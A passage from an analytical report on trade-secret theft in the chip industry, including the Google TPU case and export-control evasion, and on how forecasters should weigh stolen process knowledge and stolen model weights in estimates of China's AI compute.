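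The trade secrets covered the architecture of Google's TPUs, its GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. In 2023 Ding founded a company in China, Zhisuan, and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

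A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On 1 September, he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing.

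Before the sentencing, Ding's lawyers pointed out that the judge had concluded that Ding made no product from the files and did not seem able to get his company running (MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026)). A more capable founder would also have struggled, because making a chip would have meant turning a description of how a TPU works into a layout and then finding a foundry to manufacture it. TSMC would have had to refuse an order for a chip above the American limits, and SMIC's most advanced lines had little capacity to spare for an unknown start-up.

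The case shows little about what a capable recipient could have done with the files, because Ding never seriously tried to use them. Huawei, for example, has chip designers and access to SMIC, and could have studied how Google connects thousands of accelerators. The orchestration software might have been the most valuable part, because it could improve clusters of chips that were already in China. A country short of fabs may benefit more from knowing how to get more work out of each chip than from another chip design.

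The American government still treated the theft as a national security matter. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected to the investment firm MiraclePlus under a law on significant thefts of trade secrets (China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026)). As with Jinhua, the government could act without proving in court that the Chinese state was involved.

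### Other ways round the controls

A Chinese company that needs computing power this year has quicker options than stealing a manufacturing process. Smugglers, for example, can deliver finished chips within weeks. In October 2026 American authorities arrested a Californian chief executive accused of using false paperwork to send $300 million of Nvidia servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore (Uko, 2026, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). At roughly $300,000 for an eight-chip server, those shipments would have contained about 8,000 chips. Prosecutors have also charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over exports to China, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

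Renting chips is even easier because they stay in a data centre abroad. But the user then depends on a provider that the United States can regulate, as it does through the licence requirement of November 2026.

In the most productive evasion known so far, Huawei benefited from TSMC's process knowledge without having to absorb it, by using a front company or something very like one. American rules had stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei in 2020, but in 2024 analysts who took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator found a TSMC die inside. TSMC had made matching dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying it. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. That is enough for about a million of Huawei's later 910C accelerators,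 which use two each.

Legal sales could be as large. By May 2026, BIS had approved licences for about a hundred times as many chips as the Californian case involved. These sales depend on both governments, and Nvidia's sales had stopped by November.

All of these routes deliver working chips, whereas stolen process knowledge would take years to produce any. It might eventually yield a supply that the United States cannot interrupt, because the chips would be made and used in China. A government planning for the next decade therefore has reason to pursue it alongside smuggling, but it would not help a company that has to train a model within months.

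### Whether controls provoke theft

Critics argue that export controls encourage the very theft that could undermine them. A firm that can buy a machine or a chip saves some money by stealing the know-how, but a firm that cannot buy one may need that know-how to have a product at all. Proofpoint saw an increase in phishing in Taiwan's chip industry in 2025, which fits this argument.

Defenders of the controls reply that the thefts came before the broad American controls of 2022, and mostly before the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. TSMC accused SMIC of theft in 2003. Employees copied ASML's software in 2015 and took Micron's and Samsung's memory secrets in 2016, and the Chimera intruders entered NXP in 2017. The Chinese government had made a domestic chip industry a national goal by 2014, which gave Chinese firms a reason to steal even while they could still buy almost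 everything.

These dates show that theft occurs without controls, but not that controls have no effect on the amount of theft. Counting cases cannot settle the matter either, because companies and governments have been looking harder for theft since 2022. A better clue comes from 2026, when Beijing held back bulk imports of H200s, even after Washington had allowed them, to reduce dependence on American technology. A government with that aim will want foreign process knowledge whether or not its companies can buy the chips.

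The controls probably increase the motive to steal and change which secrets are worth stealing. Because China cannot buy EUV scanners, knowledge of EUV optics, or of ways to print finer features with DUV, is more valuable to a thief. TSMC's newest recipes are less useful to SMIC for the same reason, since many of their steps require EUV scanners. Looser controls on machines might reduce the incentive to steal those recipes, but would give Chinese fabs the equipment to use any they already had.

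## How intrusion risk should enter forecasts of national AI capability

Stolen process knowledge cannot replace missing machines or memory, so anyone forecasting the capabilities of China's AI developers has to consider how much time a theft might save, which chips it would affect, and whether another shortage would cancel the gain. Published forecasts have dealt much more with the theft of finished AI models.

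### What published forecasts count

AI 2027, the best-known forecast of this kind, centres on China's theft of the leading American model's weights in early 2027. The AI Futures Project, an American research group, published the scenario in April 2025. In it, China falls behind in 2026 because it is short of compute, and sends all its new chips, domestic or smuggled, to one giant data centre.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, grades companies' defences from 1 to 5 on a scale adapted from RAND, an American research institute. A company at level 3 can withstand criminal gangs and industrial spies with up to $1 million to spend, and one at level 5 can withstand the most capable states, which may spend $1 billion. Dean expected America's leading AI start-ups to stay at level 2 until 2026. The supplement also covers theft of algorithmic secrets, meaning recent discoveries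 about how to train models, and assumes that 0.5 to 1 per cent of the American employees who know these secrets are leaking them.

A companion supplement, Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), projects that China will hold about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute through 2027. It attributes that share to purchases, smuggling and SMIC's growing output of chips that are about three years behind Nvidia's. It does not list theft of chip knowledge as a cause.

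AI Futures Project has since revised parts of its work. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, the fictional theft would happen 34 months after AI 2027's publication instead of 22, in early 2028. But spies need not follow the pace of research, and could act as soon as a model is worth stealing.

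In June 2026 the group turned to knowledge about chips. Low and colleagues list espionage and recruitment among the reasons China might have lithography machines earlier than they forecast, but they do not estimate how many months either would save.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which pools the judgements of many forecasters, also names theft as a possible route to Chinese lithography machines, alongside domestic research, partnerships, recruitment and reverse-engineering. Its *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024) asked whether a Chinese EUV machine would be able to process at least 90 wafers an hour before 2030. The crowd's final forecast was 45 per cent. Nobody can tell how much of that figure depends on theft, so a forecaster who hears of a new intrusion at ASML cannot know how far to raise it. RAND later compared the crowd with a workshop of experts,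 who were slightly more accurate and stressed how little time China had, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026).

Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) estimates Huawei's chip output in detail. It includes a scenario for smuggled memory but has no term for stolen know-how. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds up chips by how China obtained them and does not model theft.

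Of these forecasts, only the work on lithography considers the theft of chip knowledge, and it gives no numerical estimate. The *Security Forecast* models the theft of weights and algorithmic secrets in detail.

### A model of China's compute

A simple model shows where stolen chip knowledge would have an effect. A country's compute is

C = I + S + R + D

where I is legally imported chips, S smuggled chips, R capacity rented abroad and D domestic output. All four need the same unit. Forecasters usually use H100-equivalents, which express a chip's arithmetic speed as a multiple of the speed of Nvidia's H100. Domestic output is

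D = e × min(P, M)

where P is the number of good processors, M the number of processors that the available HBM can equip, and e the H100-equivalents per finished chip. The number of good processors is wafers times chips per wafer times yield. Whichever of P and M is smaller is the binding constraint.

In a hypothetical example, a fab processes 10,000 wafers a month with 60 chips on each, and 30 per cent of the chips work, so it makes 180,000 good processors. Stolen process knowledge then raises the yield to 45 per cent, and output rises to 270,000. If the country has only enough HBM for 150,000 accelerators a month, it finishes 150,000 both before and after the theft.

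The theft still has some value, because the fab now needs about 5,600 wafers a month instead of 8,300 to make those 150,000 processors, and can use the wafers it saves for phone chips. If HBM supply later rises to enough for 250,000 accelerators a month, the better yield adds 70,000 to monthly output. A forecaster therefore has to work out the binding constraint again for each year.

For the four terms, ChinaTalk estimates that China had obtained about 460,000 H100-equivalents through legal imports, 452,000 through smuggling and 904,000 from its own chip companies, and could rent about 1.03 million abroad. The total of about 2.8 million (with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million) is roughly an eighth of the world's AI compute. These are accumulated stocks, so a forecaster cannot compare them directly with a year's production.

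Stolen chip knowledge affects the domestic term, which is about a third of the total. If past theft had made that term a tenth larger, it would have added about 90,000 H100-equivalents, or 3 per cent of the total. ChinaTalk's estimate for smuggling ranges from 193,500 to 1.345 million, a spread more than ten times as large as that addition. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a higher median, 660,000, and a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

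Government decisions can also matter more than theft. About 600,000 H200s are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong. Each matches an H100 in arithmetic speed, so China could increase ChinaTalk's total by about a fifth by letting them in. Forecasters may therefore have good reason to spend more effort on trade policy and smuggling than on stolen recipes, at least for the next year or two.

### Chinese chip and memory output in 2026

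Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The table breaks the estimate down by memory.

| Accelerator | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

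Together these chips amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million that Epoch expects from Nvidia. Epoch also expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Processors are less scarce. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates that SMIC can process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026, rising to 80,000 in 2027. Each Ascend 950 contains two processor dies of about 400 square millimetres, and roughly 140 such dies fit on a wafer. In an example from Epoch, 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. At the same defect density, about 35 per cent of 400-square-millimetre dies would work.

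The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in the table need 2.14 million good dies. At a yield of 35 per cent and with no packaging losses, that takes about 3,600 wafers a month, or 6 per cent of SMIC's advanced capacity. If stolen process knowledge halved defects, the yield would rise to about 59 per cent and Huawei would need only 2,100 wafers a month. SMIC would have 1,500 more wafers a month for other customers, but Huawei could not make any more accelerators with HBM.

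Stolen knowledge of memory manufacturing would have more effect. If it let Chinese companies get 50 per cent more good HBM stacks from the same wafers, Huawei could make 360,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM instead of 240,000. The 950DT has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, so the extra 120,000 accelerators would be equivalent to about 60,000 H100s. That is 7 per cent of Huawei's estimated output for the year and about 0.25 per cent of Nvidia's.

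A gain of that size is plausible for HBM because losses multiply as dies are stacked. If each of eight dies has a 95 per cent chance of bonding correctly, about 66 per cent of the stacks work (0.95 to the power of 8). If that chance rises to 98 per cent, about 85 per cent of the stacks work. These bonding figures are invented, but they show how a small improvement in one step could noticeably increase the supply of the scarcest part.

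Stolen knowledge of how to make processors would be nearly worthless to Huawei in 2026 but should become more valuable by 2028, when it could help Huawei make more accelerators. Epoch estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei's Chinese suppliers provide, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times. Huawei could respond by using more processor silicon for each gigabyte, and the supply of SMIC's wafers, rather than memory, might then limit how many accelerators it can make.

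### How to enter an uncertain theft

A forecaster can seldom know whether a theft has happened, let alone whether it helped. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that someone steals useful process knowledge, a 30 per cent chance that the recipient can absorb it if so, and a saving of 12 months if both happen. The average saving is

0.5 × 0.3 × 12 = 1.8 months

The forecast should show both possible outcomes, a 15 per cent chance of saving 12 months and an 85 per cent chance of saving none, because the average of 1.8 months is not itself a possible outcome.

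The difference matters to anyone with a deadline. Suppose an official expects a Chinese fab to master a process in 30 months without an intrusion, and is preparing a countermeasure that will take 24. If there is a 15 per cent chance that an intrusion cuts the fab's time to 18 months, the fab could be ready six months before the countermeasure. Subtracting the average time saved gives a single forecast of 28.2 months, which leaves out this risk.

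The 50 per cent should be the chance of losing useful knowledge, not of an intrusion. It could come from, for example, a 90 per cent chance that someone gets into the firm's files, an 80 per cent chance that the intruder then takes some, and a 70 per cent chance that the stolen files include process knowledge for the right node. These invented figures multiply to about 50 per cent. News of phishing at a chipmaker would justify raising only the first figure, which is already too high to rise much.

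The 12 months should be a range too. A forecaster might replace the 15 per cent chance of saving 12 months with a 5 per cent chance each of saving 6, 12 and 24 months. ChinaTalk similarly estimated smuggling with a simulation that drew values for the uncertain inputs 200,000 times and recorded the spread of totals. Its median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents because of one news story about an alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

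In a simulation of domestic output, theft would bring improvements forward in 15 per cent of the runs. In those runs, yield should improve earlier but the number of wafers should stay the same, because stolen files would not give CXMT the machines it needs to process more wafers. SemiAnalysis estimates, which Epoch uses, have CXMT starting 55,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2027 and 100,000 a month by the end of 2028. Moving the whole schedule forward by a year would put CXMT at 100,000 a month by the end of 2027, which would require it to have the machines a year early too.

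Ordinary assumptions about timing can affect a forecast more than intrusion risk does. Epoch treated the 2026 wafer figure as the rate CXMT would reach by the end of the year, and allowed five months between starting an HBM wafer and finishing an accelerator. Together, these assumptions cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 accelerator output with Chinese HBM by three quarters.

### Theft that past trends already include

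Many forecasts extrapolate from past growth. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, draws on historical growth rates, supply bottlenecks and announced data centres. Europe 2031 also follows the AI Futures Project in assuming that China's share of world compute will rise from about 11 per cent in 2026 to around 15 per cent by 2031.

Chinese firms' past growth already includes whatever they gained by theft. If prosecutors are right about Samsung's recipe, CXMT's record shows how fast a memory maker can grow with stolen knowledge. Adding a bonus for theft to a forecast based on that record would count the same gains twice.

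A forecast of a country's chip output that extends past growth should be adjusted for theft only if the amount of theft, or how much it helps, is expected to change. Suppose output has grown by 40 per cent a year and theft contributed 5 of those percentage points. If theft continues to help as much as before, the forecast should stay at 40 per cent, because past growth already includes the effect of theft. A forecaster who adds another 5 points will overestimate output by about 15 per cent after four years. If better security ended the theft, growth would fall to 35 per cent.

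A forecaster who adjusts for theft should be able to name a change that justifies the adjustment. For example, AI agents could make theft more common, or theft could become more useful if China built a working EUV machine. Longer prison sentences and better monitoring might reduce it.

Low and colleagues base their forecasts on the history of another company, ASML. ASML made its progress without the benefit of stolen ASML designs, so it is reasonable to adjust these forecasts for Chinese espionage. One of their methods, however, counts from China's 2025 EUV prototype, which already reflects what former ASML engineers knew, so the adjustment there should cover only later gains. Another method takes the 23 years between the start of commercial EUV development in 1997 and TSMC's 5-nanometre production in 2020, and adds them to the start of China's effort. This method gives dates from 2038 to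 2044 and allows a larger adjustment.

Foreign parts can cause a similar error. More than half of ChinaTalk's 904,000 "homegrown" H100-equivalents come from Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has relied on TSMC's dies and South Korean HBM. A forecaster who extends this growth assumes that Huawei can keep replenishing a stockpile that Epoch expects it to use up.

### Why stolen models act faster than stolen recipes

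CXMT took about seven years to reach mass production with an allegedly stolen recipe, and manufacturing time adds to the delay. JP Morgan estimates reported by Tom's Hardware suggest that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend processor, compared with about three months at TSMC for similar nodes. Even if SMIC could use a stolen recipe immediately, the first additional chips would therefore arrive about eight months later.

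A thief doesn't need a chip factory to use a stolen model. Anyone with the weights and enough accelerators can run it once the software is working, and can train it further. The weights are a large file, and Dean thinks companies can protect them by restricting fast connections out of their data centres. Algorithmic secrets are harder to protect because they are small. Dean's test for a damaging leak is a kilobyte of the most important recent findings, which is less than 200 words and short enough to memorise.

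Distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, does not require a break-in, because a developer can collect the answers through the stronger model's public service. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes a White House memorandum from April 2026 that found "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, mainly by entities in China. But Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, said that several other factors, including Chinese researchers' own ingenuity, were at least as important to Chinese progress. A forecast that treats every Chinese advance as copied would wrongly predict that better security would stop China's progress.

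The gap between Chinese and American models limits what a thief can gain. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best public American ones at the start of December 2026. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. Stealing the weights of a public American model would therefore save a Chinese developer a few months at most in general ability, though stealing an unreleased model could save more. The forecasting group Sentinel gives a 73 per cent chance that a Chinese model will match Anthropic's Claude Fable by March 2027, so stealing that model would mostly hasten a result that is already likely.

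A few months can still be worth a great deal of hardware. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report, write that the compute a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If Chinese developers stole three months of such progress, each chip would do the work of

2^(3/8) ≈ 1.3 chips

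The extra 30 per cent of ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100-equivalents is about 840,000, almost as much as Huawei's whole estimated output for 2026. The real gain would probably be smaller, because Chinese researchers may already have found many of the same improvements and some of the American lead comes from having more chips. But the comparison explains why, at least over a period of months, forecasters of AI capability worry more about algorithmic secrets than about etching recipes.

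Chips still matter to a country that has stolen model weights, because with few accelerators it can run only a limited number of copies, whether for customers or for its own research. The distribution of chips among developers matters too. Dean estimated that China used 14 per cent of the world's AI compute in late 2024, but that its most ambitious AI projects had only about 3 per cent of the world total. In AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, China gathers 10 per cent of the world's compute into a single project. Pooling chips this way would more than triple the share those projects had, and it would not require stealing any recipes.

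### Signs that should move a forecast

Chinese HBM is the most important thing to watch, and reports about it conflict. According to TrendForce, a market research firm that relays press reports, CXMT has begun small-scale production of HBM3E and plans to expand it significantly in 2027. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* cites industry sources who said CXMT was still testing HBM3, an older generation, and was unlikely to mass-produce it in 2026. If they are right, Epoch's figure of 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM is too high. Teardowns that found CXMT's memory in Ascend chips from several production batches would be better evidence than either report, and would justify a higher forecast whether or not theft had helped CXMT.

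Prices give a rougher indication. According to TrendForce, the Ascend 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000, and the older 910C rose from about 90,000 to more than 110,000. These increases suggest that supply is not keeping up with demand. A sustained fall would be a reason to look for a new source of chips or memory, although weaker demand could also lower prices.

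Forecasters may be able to infer changes in SMIC's yield, which the company keeps secret, from the size of Huawei's dies. The 910C had two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres, and the 950 has two of about 400. Epoch thinks Huawei probably made the dies smaller because SMIC's process produces too many defects. At the defect density in Epoch's phone-chip example, the larger die would have a yield of about 18 per cent, half that of the smaller one. If Huawei returned to large dies made by SMIC, forecasters should raise their estimate of SMIC's yield, but they could not tell from the chip alone whether the improvement came from SMIC's own experiments or from stolen knowledge.

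For lithography, orders and daily use are more informative than announcements. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* notes that rumours of Chinese advances, including claims of 5-nanometre capability, have circulated for years and proved false. Low and colleagues would pay most attention to whether SMIC installs many Chinese immersion scanners in its production lines. Chinese fabs have usually avoided domestic scanners when they could get ASML's, so a large order would suggest either that the machines had become good enough or that the government had forced the fabs to buy them. The number of wafers the machines then processed would help show which.

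China's purchases of other equipment show which stolen knowledge it could use. The Dutch company Besi makes machines that bond dies face to face, a step Huawei needs for its stacked chips. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter, according to Epoch, and American export controls do not explicitly cover this equipment. China would therefore have the machines to use stolen bonding recipes, but not stolen EUV recipes. The theft of bonding recipes from a leading packaging firm should change a forecast for 2030 more than the theft of TSMC's 2-nanometre files.

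A report that hackers have targeted or entered a chip firm should change a forecast of chip output very little. Evidence that a fab has used stolen process knowledge deserves more weight, particularly if the knowledge concerns high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and has not yet affected production. A court case about a recipe that has been in use for years may not change the forecast at all, because the output figures already include the recipe's effect.

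Forecasters would need to respond much faster to a confirmed theft of a leading model's weights, revising their estimates of the thief's AI capability within days. Their estimates of its chip production could stay the same. One of the open predictions for 2026 to 2027 in the State of AI Report, an annual industry review, is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model.
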